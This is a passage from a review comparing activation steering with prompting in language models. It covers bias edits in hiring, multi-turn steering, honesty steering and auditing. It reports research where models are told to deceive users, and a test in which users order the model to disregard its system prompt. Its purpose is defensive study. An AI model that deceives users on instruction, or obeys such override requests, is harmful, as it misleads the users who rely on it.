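VERS saves the most tokens and loses the most accuracy. On the 322 GSM8K questions outside the easy set, the prompt saved 32.1 percent of tokens and raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while VERS saved 51.0 percent with no clear change in accuracy. Vitenko concludes that VERS gains little over a prompt on easy questions and that the prompt can be better on harder ones. The comparison somewhat favours VERS, because Vitenko tuned its strength and starting point on other questions but used only one wording of the prompt. Random vectors of the same magnitude made answers to MATH-500 longer, so the savings from VERS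 don't come merely from disturbing the activations.

The difference of means has a weaker effect at these settings, but it was applied at only half the strength of N. In a smaller test at equal strength, both directions removed about 90 percent of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, but VERS shortened the median chain of thought by 55 percent and the difference of means shortened it by 27 percent. N apparently does more than remove doubt, even though the template only replaces a prediction of doubt with one of ordinary progress.

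Hard problems expose the cost. Vitenko carried N into larger Qwen3 models with fitted linear maps and tested four sizes on 128 competition problems:

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Change with VERS | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| 8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| 30B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| 235B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

The loss also grew with difficulty on MATH-500, from zero at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest, probably because VERS removes useful checks along with useless ones. One of the 35 original paragraph breaks comes just before a check that finds the calculated area is 624, not the 288 given in the problem. The template replaces that check with a prediction that the derivation will continue. Vitenko tried building the direction only from checks that had left a correct answer unchanged, but it was almost identical to one built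 from checks that had corrected an error, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98.

### The reverse edit

If the text specified the vector precisely, the doubt template should produce a vector that makes the model check more. Vitenko built this direction, P, from the same 35 explanations. At strengths from 0.25 to 1, P made answers 3 to 15 percent longer but did not measurably increase the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. Subtracting N at a strength of 0.25 raised that number from 28.7 to 53.2 per solution.

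The two templates have opposite meanings, but their vectors are almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.022). This may be because the explanations already predicted doubt, so replacing that prediction with the doubt template changed little. That would also explain why single doubt edits worked at positions before ordinary paragraphs. Building P from those positions might therefore work better, but Vitenko did not test this.

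Nobody knows whether VERS needs the verbalizer's explanations at all. Vitenko suggests giving the reconstructor two handwritten texts, one about checking and one about continuing, and using the difference between its outputs, but did not run this test either. Some results suggest that handwritten texts could work. Directions built from different solutions or different paragraph breaks had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.999 with one another, whereas five paraphrases of the template gave directions with an average similarity of only 0.754, so the template's wording affected N more than the choice of activations to explain. If handwritten texts did equally well, VERS would still be a way to turn words into a vector, but its success would be little evidence that the explanations described the model's reasoning.

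### HyperSteer: from an instruction to a vector

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the explanation and trains a network to produce a steering vector from an instruction. This network, called a hypernetwork because it generates parameters for another network, is a modified copy of the Gemma model it steers, with some of the last layers removed. It reads an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and a small MLP turns its final activation into a vector. Gemma then answers the user's question with this vector added to the residual stream at every token.

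The training examples come from about 16,000 SAE feature labels, each with 72 questions and responses that show the concept. Training adjusts the hypernetwork so that adding its vector makes Gemma more likely to write those responses. Because training rewards only the output, the vector doesn't have to resemble the SAE feature behind the label. It also doesn't have to match any activation that Gemma produced, unlike the output of an NLA's reconstructor.

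Sun and colleagues tried three versions. The first sees only the instruction, so it gives the same vector for every question. The second also reads the question, and the third attends to Gemma's activations on the question. These are their AxBench scores, out of 2, for concepts included in training and for 500 new ones:

| Method | 2B, trained concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, trained concepts | 9B, new concepts |
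|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, with the question | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, with activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

With access to the activations, HyperSteer matched prompting on concepts it had trained on but scored lower than prompting on new ones. Its score for new concepts on the 9B model was still well above the 0.630 of ReFT-r1, which trains a separate vector for every concept. The large gain from using the activations suggests that the best vector for a written concept depends on the question.

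FLAS, from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, takes this further. Instead of adding one vector, it moves each token's activation in three steps, and a network that has read the concept's description recalculates the direction before each step:

next activation = current activation + (T/3) × v(current activation, time, description)

T sets the strength. If v always gave the same vector, the three steps would add up to ordinary steering with strength T. In practice, the paths curve and differ between tokens. With a single step, the score for new concepts on the 2B model fell from 1.015 to 0.837. FLAS beat prompting on both models, but only narrowly on the larger one. It overtook prompting only when trained on enough concepts, somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500.

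*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a similar network in a way that resembles editing an explanation. The network is given one description of the current behaviour and one of the desired behaviour. It moves the activation partway back towards random noise using the first description, then forward again using the second.

High AxBench scores can hide damage elsewhere. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured language quality, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. No activation edit expressed the concept more strongly than a steering prompt without also causing more side effects on average. In a test with 50 concepts on the 2B model, the changes from the unsteered model were:

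| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.343 | 0.156 |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 |

FLAS added slightly more of the concept than the prompt did but reduced relevance six times as much. When users asked their questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the prompt kept all of its improvement in the overall score, HyperSteer kept 57 percent and FLAS 43 percent. Yang and colleagues used 500 concepts instead of 16,000, which may have worsened both networks' performance.

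### What the vector carries beyond the words

A written edit makes the researcher's intention easy to see. A reader can compare the two explanations and see that "reward" became "penalty", but has to infer the intention behind a difference of means from the texts used to compute it. However, the words describe only the change the researcher asked for, and the vector the network produces in response may not match it.

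For an NLA, the result depends partly on wording that is irrelevant to the intended change. In the released NLA that Denamganaï studied, an ordinary paraphrase usually moved the reconstruction only a little, but 5 percent of paraphrases moved it by more than a quarter of the distance to the explanation of a different conversation. Reading the paraphrases did not reveal which ones would. Shuffling the words moved the reconstruction about seven times as far as a typical paraphrase. A steering vector was similarly sensitive to paraphrasing the VERS templates, with a cosine similarity of 0.754, or an angle of about 41 degrees.

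Rescaling can then magnify these accidental effects. In Denamganaï's experiment, changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, which is a distance of about 0.028 for vectors of length one. Steering at α = 0.5 would make that difference about 18 times larger relative to the length of the activation, including any part of it that came from the wording rather than the meaning. Averaging over several explanations, as in the reward experiment, removes effects that vary between them but not effects they all share, such as those from the phrasing of a fixed template.

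Poor reconstruction adds to the uncertainty. Vitenko's NLA explained 63 percent of the variance in activations from web pages and chats, but only 30 percent in activations from chains of thought, where VERS operates. Subtracting two reconstructions cancels the errors they share, but it can't recover a distinction the reconstructor never learned to make. At full strength, VERS also made the smallest model switch to Chinese in 37 percent of its solutions to competition problems. The template has nothing to do with language, but any edit this strong might have unintended effects.

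HyperSteer has no reconstruction error in this sense, because it isn't trained to reconstruct anything. But its vectors can encode anything that made the training responses more likely, including patterns typical of GPT-4o-mini, which wrote them. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the quality of the feature labels limits the method.

Researchers could test how much of an edit's effect comes from its stated meaning by putting the same claim in the prompt. In the reward experiment, they could state in the prompt that even numbers are penalised, measure how this changes the activations at the token they had edited, and compare that change with Δ. If the two pointed in similar directions and had similar effects on the answers, the vector would mostly encode the stated claim.

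## Which route holds up under realistic detail, long conversations and opposing instructions?

Neither route is more robust in every situation. For example, researchers have tried both routes to make a model ignore applicants' race and gender in hiring. In one study, realistic details made the prompt instructions fail, but the activation edits kept working. In another, both the instructions and the edits were fragile.

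### Anti-bias instructions in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which job applicants to interview. They used real information technology résumés and changed only the signs of race and gender, such as the applicant's name, so any difference in interview rates between the groups measures bias.

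The instructions against bias came in four versions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. Results are averages over all four versions unless stated otherwise. The instructions worked when the prompt contained little more than a résumé and a request for a decision. With these simple prompts, the gap between Black and white candidates was about 2 percentage points or less in four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3.

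Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points, although the anti-bias instructions stayed the same. Across all models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, or 15 with some individual versions of the instruction.

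Small changes to the prompt made the bias appear or disappear. When the prompt included Meta's details and the models answered only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then leading commercial models, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering. Bias came back when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10 percent of candidates. For that condition, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

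Whenever realistic details caused a gap, it favoured Black over white candidates and female over male ones. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size. The bias also didn't show in the models' written reasoning. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

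### Fixing race and gender at a neutral value

For the activation edit, Karvonen and Marks computed a race direction and a gender direction at every layer. Each is a difference of means between two groups. They divided every coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length one. The edit, called affine concept editing, fixes the activation's component along each direction at a neutral value:

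h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

Here u is the direction and b is the midpoint of the two groups' average components. The researchers subtracted one such term for race and one for gender, at every token and every layer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average component along the race direction is 11 for one group and 9 for the other, so the midpoint b is 10. Setting an activation's component to b would then change it from 11.2 to 10, a move of only 1.2. Setting it to zero would move it by 11.2 and hide the difference between the groups no better. In preliminary tests, setting the components to zero worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because their activations are unusually large.

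Affine editing also works without knowing which group a model favours. A researcher who added a constant vector would have to choose which group to push towards and how hard, and the right choices could change with the company in the prompt.

With the edit, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. This held with details about Meta or General Motors and under the top-10-percent rule. The anti-bias instructions were still in the prompt, so this result reflects the combined effect of the instructions and the edit.

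The directions came from short decision scenarios written by a language model, but the edit also worked on real résumés and on clues other than names. In one test, anonymised résumés listed membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white university, such as Emory. The models favoured graduates of the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the gap. This resembles a mediation test. If holding the race direction constant removes the college's effect, the college was probably affecting decisions through the model's representation of race.

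The edit had small side effects. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Where a model had shown no bias before the edit, its average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. However, the study covers only two races and two genders, and its prompts mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that real screening would include. Karvonen and Marks could test only instructions on the commercial models because they had no access to those models' activations.

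### A bulleted list breaks an edit

In smaller models, instructions against bias did even worse. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B invented profiles of university and job applicants, in which only the name suggested the applicant's race. They compared the model's decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no) on the same profile with an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a white name:

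bias score = 100 × average over profiles of the standard deviation across the four decisions

If a model accepts two of the four applicants and rejects the other two, the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives the maximum score of 50. A model that rejects everyone scores 0, so the acceptance rate matters too. These are the results for Gemma, with changes in acceptance in percentage points:

| Method | Admissions: bias | Admissions: acceptance | Hiring: bias | Hiring: acceptance |
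|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 13.5 | – | 8.6 | – |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 19.6 | −25.2 | 20.3 | −20.3 |
| Same, adding that it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | −13.4 | 20.6 | −36.0 |
| Instruction calling fairness "very important" | 5.5 | −51.6 | 0.0 | −64.4 |
| Averaging the race subspace | 5.8 | +5.0 | 5.3 | +2.3 |
| Removing the race subspace | 2.6 | +7.6 | 0.0 | −64.4 |

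A request not to discriminate increased the bias, and stressing the importance of not discriminating made Gemma reject nearly every applicant. Llama tended to have the opposite problem, accepting almost everyone after most of the instructions.

The edits in the last two rows use a subspace, a set of directions instead of just one. Nguyen and Tan trained it so that replacing this part of one applicant's activation with the same part of another's changed the decision as if they had swapped the names. To reduce bias, they then replaced each applicant's part with an average over many applicants:

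h′ = (h − Ph) + Ph̄

Ph is the part of the activation inside the subspace, and h̄ is the average activation. The edit was applied in one layer, at the last token of the prompt. It reduced Gemma's bias by 57 percent in admissions and 38 percent in hiring. It reduced Llama's bias by 32 percent in admissions but failed in hiring.

Nguyen and Tan then took a subspace trained on admissions profiles written as prose and applied it in three new settings:

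| New setting for Gemma | Bias before | Bias after averaging | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Race stated in the profile | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |

The edit still worked when the task changed, but not when the layout changed. With a bulleted list, Gemma accepted about 4 percent of applicants, so the lower bias score is weak evidence that the edit worked. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation reduced the bias about as much as averaging only the race subspace, which suggests that the subspace contributed little. Removing the subspace in that setting increased the bias from 22.3 to 28.9, although the same kind of edit had cut it by 81 percent in the original admissions task.

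Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks had more success. Their models were much larger, and they edited only two directions, though at every layer and token. Gemma's race subspace has 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. A subspace that large can easily include information that depends on the profile's layout, so an average computed from one layout may be wrong for another. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so these explanations are untested.

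### Twenty turns of conversation

Most tests of steering cover only one answer. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, points out that researchers calibrate steering vectors almost entirely in single exchanges, although models increasingly work as agents that use tools.

A test in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* shows how much can change over a longer exchange. Qwen3-8B held 30 conversations with each method, covering five AxBench concepts, such as islands or negative reviews of art. After an opening request came 19 fixed follow-up questions that the model could answer only by referring back to earlier turns. A judge rated each reply for concept and fluency from 0 to 2. The table gives the percentage of replies with at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and then the last three:

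| Method | Shows the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Difference of means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Filtered difference of means | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |

The prompted model stayed fluent but gradually stopped mentioning the concept. The model steered with an ordinary difference of means kept mentioning it about as often as before, but began repeating the same phrases over and over.

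The paper introduces the filtered vector, which starts from the difference between the concept's mean activation and the average of all concepts' means. The method then discards directions along which other concepts' texts vary as much as the target's do, since these probably carry topic or style instead of the concept. The result suggests that a long conversation doesn't have to ruin steered text if the vector carries little besides the concept. With the ordinary vector, only 36 percent of replies were acceptable even at the start.

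The filtered vector's final lead over the system prompt, 80 percent to 71, is less certain because it comes from one model and 30 conversations per method. The system prompt was also just one plain sentence telling the model to focus on the concept throughout its responses. Repeating the instruction every few turns might have kept the concept from fading.

### How repeated edits build up

A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in its KV cache. Editing a token's activations at one layer also changes that token's cache entries at all later layers. The next token receives its own edit and also attends to the altered entries. By the twentieth turn, the cache contains entries for thousands of edited tokens.

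A simple model with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose each edit shifts a token by 1, and each token also picks up half the average shift of the tokens before it. The first token shifts by 1, the second by 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the third by 1 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.625. The shifts approach 2, so an edit strength that suits the first token eventually has almost twice the effect. If tokens picked up the whole average instead of half, the shifts would grow without limit.

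Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe this build-up and propose changing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt:

K′ = K + c₁S₁ and V′ = V + c₂S₂

K and V are the stored key and value of one prompt token. S₁ and S₂ are differences of means for keys and values, and c₁ and c₂ set the strengths. The model never processes stored vectors again, so a change in one layer doesn't alter the stored vectors in the next, and the researchers can edit every layer without the edits compounding.

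For reasoning problems, the cache edit used vectors computed from worked examples with and without written-out reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 74.3 to 79.3 percent. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy to 77.1 percent, and ordinary activation steering left it at 74.2. On the GSM8K maths problems, however, the cache edit lowered the model's accuracy from 68.5 to 67.2 percent, while the prompt raised it to 71.6.

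These tests did not include conversations, so it is unknown whether a single cache edit would prevent the collapse over 20 turns. Its effect might fade as an instruction's does, since any one token's share of the attention tends to shrink as the conversation grows.

The loops may also have a simpler cause than the cache. A model that has repeated a phrase several times is likely to repeat it again, with or without an edit. Researchers could test this by keeping the words of the earlier turns, recomputing their activations without the edit, and steering only the new reply. The loops should stop if the edited cache caused them and continue if the model was copying its own text.

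### Honesty under an instruction to deceive

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested whether editing activations can keep a model honest when its system prompt tells it to deceive the user. In each scenario, the system prompt gives the model a role, describes a mistake it has made (such as missing a security flaw in a code review), and ends by telling it either to report truthfully or to deflect. The affected user then asks about the mistake.

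The researchers trained a probe to separate activations from honest and deceptive answers in 50 scenarios. Its direction v closely matched the difference of means, which may be why it steered better than the probes in AxBench. The probe also gives a threshold m: if a token's component h·v is below m, the activation looks deceptive. Herbster and colleagues compared three edits:

- The uniform edit adds the same vector to every token.
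- The target edit moves each token below the threshold to a fixed value s, typical of honest answers: h′ = h + (s − h·v)v.
- The mirror edit reflects each token below the threshold to the other side: h′ = h + 2α(m − h·v)v, where α = 1 gives an exact reflection.

Suppose m = 0, s = 2.5, α = 1 and the uniform edit adds 4 (invented numbers). Three tokens then change as follows:

| Component before the edit | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
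|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Neither the target edit nor the mirror edit changes the third token. They differ most on the second token, which is barely below the threshold. The target edit moves it by 2.6 and the mirror edit by 0.2.

On new scenarios, a judge rated the honesty of Llama-3.3-70B at about 23 out of 100 when it was instructed to deflect and 93 when it was instructed to be truthful. With the instruction to deflect still in place, the edits raised the rating to between 62 and 77, closing about half to three quarters of the gap, while coherence stayed at 87 to 89. The truthful baseline had no competing instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how well a request for honesty would work alongside the instruction to deflect.

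The edits also continued to work across several turns. In 20 five-turn conversations, a simulated user asked about a different hidden detail each turn, and all three edits kept the model about as honest as the truthful baseline. Another 40 conversations, of ten turns each, tested compassion under an instruction to be dismissive. All three edits restored compassion, but coherence declined only with the uniform edit. In both tests, the uniform edit caused the most repetition and the mirror edit the least. Editing fewer tokens, and by no more than necessary, therefore seems to limit how much these problems build up over a conversation.

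The edits differed more in how much they worsened the model's answers to everyday instructions. AlpacaEval compares a steered model's answers to such instructions with the unsteered model's, so a win rate of 50 percent means no loss. With honesty steering on Llama, the win rate was about 42 percent for the mirror edit and only about 9 percent for both the uniform and target edits. The target edit's rate was low because many tokens in ordinary answers fall near or below the honesty threshold in Llama, and the edit moves all of them the whole way to s. In Qwen3.6-27B, the target edit did not cause this damage.

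Herbster and colleagues then used the same honesty direction in settings unlike the training scenarios:

| Test with Llama-3.3-70B | No edit | Target edit | Mirror edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Same, after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Games won against steered liars | 49% | 95% | 80% |

In the MASK benchmark, models are told to lie about things they know. In the second row, other training on risky financial data had made the model broadly less honest, but a direction computed before that training still worked. The last row comes from *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors win by lying to the other players. The researchers steered only the impostors.

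The target edit's 95 percent may partly reflect bad play rather than honesty. An impostor that plays badly also loses, and this edit had damaged Llama's everyday answers about as much as the uniform edit did. The mirror edit's 80 percent is better evidence that honesty made the difference.

### Users who tell the model to ignore its instructions

Opposition can also come from the user. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, compared the two routes at keeping a concept out of a model's answers. Wu also led the work on AxBench. The new training method makes one direction useful for both adding and suppressing a concept. When training adds the direction, it rewards the model for preferring a response with the concept to an ordinary one. It also rewards the opposite preference after this edit:

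h′ = h − max(0, h·v)v

The edit removes the component along v only where it is positive, so it leaves tokens without the concept unchanged. In the tests, the researchers suppressed a concept by adding the trained vector with a negative strength.

They scored answers as in AxBench but replaced the concept rating with 2 minus that rating, so a good answer is fluent, relevant and free of the concept. In the ordinary test, another model had rewritten the users' requests to draw the concept out. In the test under attack, users explicitly told the model to disregard its system prompt. These are the scores for two Gemma-3 models:

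| Method | 12B, ordinary | 27B, ordinary | 12B, under attack | 27B, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction before the request | 1.297 | 1.258 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Instruction after the request | – | – | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Trained vector | 1.035 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The instruction was better at ordinary suppression, but under attack the vector scored two to three times as high as the better-placed instruction. The larger model resisted attacks less than the smaller one, probably because a model that follows instructions well also obeys when the user tells it to ignore the others.

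The ordinary scores and those under attack are not directly comparable, because the ordinary test used 100 concepts from SAE labels, while the test under attack used 20 simple rules that a script could check. The difference between the methods within each test is therefore better evidence than the drop in scores from one test to the other.

Wu and colleagues also tried a less direct attack, filling the prompt with many examples of the model breaking the rule. In Gemma-3 12B, the vector resisted this much better than an instruction placed before the examples, and about as well as one placed after the user's request. However, when the instruction came after the request, the model sometimes revealed it to the user.

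Enough opposing text in the prompt can probably still outweigh an activation edit. In the belief formula of Bigelow and colleagues, examples in the prompt and the strength of an edit both add to the log odds of a behaviour, so enough examples should outweigh any fixed vector. Suppose the examples raise a concept's component from 1 to 6 and an edit subtracts 3. The component ends at 3, still above its original value of 1. An edit that holds the component at a constant value would not have this weakness, although the examples might still affect the behaviour through other directions.

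### Side effects of a vector

A vector can carry more than its concept, so the choice of source texts can change what the edit does. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* reports a test on ten AxBench concepts that deliberately drew about 90 percent of the source texts from one group of topics. The vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that topic group, and the steering score fell by 46 percent, from 0.565 to 0.306. After filtering, the similarity was 0.07 and the score fell by 12 percent. A developer who collects examples of a behaviour from a single product could easily create the same problem by accident.

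The strength of an edit is also hard to carry over from one use to another. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B simulate 100 survey participants. In the prompt condition, the simulated participants did a task psychologists often use to induce a feeling, writing about an event such as a time when they felt grateful or lacked control. In the other condition, they skipped the writing and Fan added a difference of means taken from human writing to the model's activations. For gratitude, one strength matched the effect of the writing task, but stronger edits overshot it, and the two directions of steering had uneven effects. Fan concludes that whether an edit can replace a prompt depends on what one measures.

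Steering can also change a model's safety behaviour. Herbster and colleagues cite studies by Korznikov and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues, who found that ordinary steering can compromise behaviours it was not meant to affect. They also cite SteeringSafety, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues that covers 17 safety datasets, where other traits often changed unintentionally along with the intended one. A developer who steers a model towards compassion should therefore check whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

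Instructions can also make a model's answers worse. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and one score on it combines how often answers are true and how often they are informative. A short instruction lowered this score for Gemma-2-9B from 79.5 to 71.9, while the filtered vector raised it to 92.2.

### Which changes defeat which route

An instruction is part of the text, so other text can override it, even without contradicting it. For example, a company's careers page was enough to bring back hiring bias. A direct contradiction from the user weakens the instruction more, and may be more effective on more capable models. Long conversations have a milder effect, in that the requested concept fades but the model's answers remain fluent.

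An edit depends on the new activations resembling those the researchers used to choose its direction, neutral value and strength. Text can make the activations differ without opposing the edit, as the bulleted list did. But an explicit order to deceive did not stop the honesty edits from working, probably because the researchers had computed the direction from activations under such orders. In a long conversation, an edit applied at every token can become too strong even though its strength setting stays the same, and the text then degenerates while the concept remains.

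The two routes fail for different reasons, so one can sometimes work where the other doesn't. Karvonen and Marks's hiring edit worked in prompts where the anti-bias instructions alone had failed. But a change of layout or an instruction about fairness can make an edited model reject almost every applicant, so each combination needs testing in the format and at the length people will use.

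## Which route is easier to audit?

It depends on what the auditor wants to know. A steering prompt is easier to read, and anyone who can use the model can test it. An activation edit is easier to specify exactly, but finding out what it means takes experiments inside the model. An auditor may ask four things about either:

- What did its author intend?
- What exactly did the author apply?
- What did it change inside the model?
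- What else did it change?

### The four questions

A prompt usually makes its author's intention obvious. "Mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer" needs no explanation, whereas the corresponding steering vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. To interpret the vector, a reader has to rely on its label, which may be wrong, or on the texts used to derive it. Some prompts are also obscure, such as the request for "a lack answer" that made Gemma write less.

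An activation edit specifies an internal change more precisely than a prompt does. The vector, layer, token positions, strength and formula define the edit completely, so two people with the same model can make the same change, apart from rounding. The text of a prompt is just as exact, but it doesn't specify how the prompt will change the activations.

When a vector is added to the activations, the auditor knows the immediate internal change in advance and only has to measure its effect on later layers. The internal change from a prompt isn't known in advance, so the auditor has to measure all of it, which requires access to the activations.

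The auditor has to run the same broad tests for a prompt as for a vector, because reading either one does not reveal its side effects.

### Locality and reversibility

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, rated methods of adapting language models on eight criteria. They describe steering as local and reversible. Reversibility is one of the eight criteria, but locality is not. The closest is specificity, which means changing the intended behaviour with little effect on others. These are their ratings on the five criteria most relevant to an audit, where + means that studies commonly demonstrate the property and 0 means that the evidence is mixed or thin:

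| Method | Specificity | Reversibility | Reliability | Composability | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0 | + | 0 | + | + |
| Difference of means | + | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Trained vector | + | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| SAE feature | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Prompting does better than editing activations on usability, the criterion closest to ease of audit. Usability includes how transparent a method is to someone analysing it.

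Ostermann and colleagues' ratings for specificity look too generous to steering. An edit that changes only one layer can still affect many behaviours. Ostermann and colleagues cite a study in which steering lowered MMLU scores by only 2 to 4 percent, but Yang and colleagues found that any edit that expressed a concept more strongly than a prompt also caused more side effects on average. Ostermann and colleagues based their ratings on published results, without new experiments, and call them indicative.

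An auditor can exactly undo either intervention in a new conversation, so reversibility doesn't make one route easier to audit than the other. Removing the intervention partway through a conversation leaves the earlier answers in the context, along with the stored keys and values that the model computed under the intervention. An auditor who wants a clean comparison should therefore start a new conversation.

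Ostermann and colleagues also warn that steering can give a misleading sense of understanding. Developers can switch edits on and off while a system runs, which makes it harder to establish what caused an answer. A log of the full text would include a system prompt but not any edits, so developers need to log edits separately.

### Checking what a vector means

An edit that works doesn't prove that its label is right. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared 960 other directions, including random ones, with a difference-of-means vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic.

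For a fair comparison, every direction has to disturb the model equally. Vectors of the same length may not, so Luo and colleagues matched the directions on their average effect on unrelated prompts:

κ = average KL(predictions without the edit ‖ predictions with the edit)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero if they are identical. If an edit shifts the probabilities of two equally likely words to 71 and 29 percent, the divergence is about 0.1. Luo and colleagues adjusted each direction's strength until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the effect on sycophancy.

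The intended vector raised the score for resisting sycophancy by 4.23, and its opposite lowered the score by 3.90, so the direction mattered. But random directions also raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter as much as the intended vector. Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the intended vector had 73 percent of its effect. Many quite different vectors could therefore have received the same label.

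Some of the comparison directions came from the same pairs of texts as the vector, with the two texts in each pair swapped at random. This is a stricter control, but a quarter of these directions still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the vector. Four of the 320 beat the vector, and all four had similarities above 0.8. An auditor who uses such a control should report how closely its directions resemble the vector being tested.

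The most revealing test, by Luo and colleagues, put each of 64 facts in two prompts, one where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. They ran it on Qwen and a DeepSeek model and scored each model in two ways. The vector improved all four scores when the user was wrong but worsened three of them when the user was right. In those three cases, the vector seems to have made the model contradict the user, which an auditor could mistake for honesty if they tested only prompts where the user was wrong. The same check would work for a prompt that tells a model not to defer to users.

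### One bias audit, done both ways

Auditors can also use prompts and activation edits to test a model. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used both to measure racial bias on invented court cases where the only evidence was something the defendant had said.

In the prompt versions, they either changed the dialect of the statement, between African American Language and White Mainstream English, or stated the defendant's race. In the edit versions, they moved the activation to a neutral point along a race vector and then added the vector at strengths from −1 to 1. The bias score is the slope of the line relating the conviction rate to the strength. They computed one vector from texts in the two dialects and another from texts in which people wrote as members of a racial group. Positive scores mean more convictions for Black defendants:

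| Model | Prompt: dialect | Prompt: stated race | Edit: dialect vector | Edit: identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B, a legal model | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Both vectors always show the same direction of bias, while the two kinds of prompt give very different results. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that editing activations gives a more robust audit.

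However, prompting and steering can have opposite effects. When a prompt states the race, all four models convict Black defendants less often, but steering towards the same concept makes them convict more often. Training may have made the models more cautious when a text mentions race, and steering may bypass that caution. In a related test for gender, prompts with strong indirect cues gave results closer to those from steering, which supports this explanation.

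An auditor should report both results, because the edit shows that decisions can depend on a direction associated with race, while the prompt shows what the model does with text it might receive. Mishra and colleagues also recommend evaluating the two kinds of intervention separately, since almost no edited state has a matching prompt.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

A finding from activations can suggest what to test in a prompt. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, a distressed user wrote at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. One might guess that the word "vodka" was the reason.

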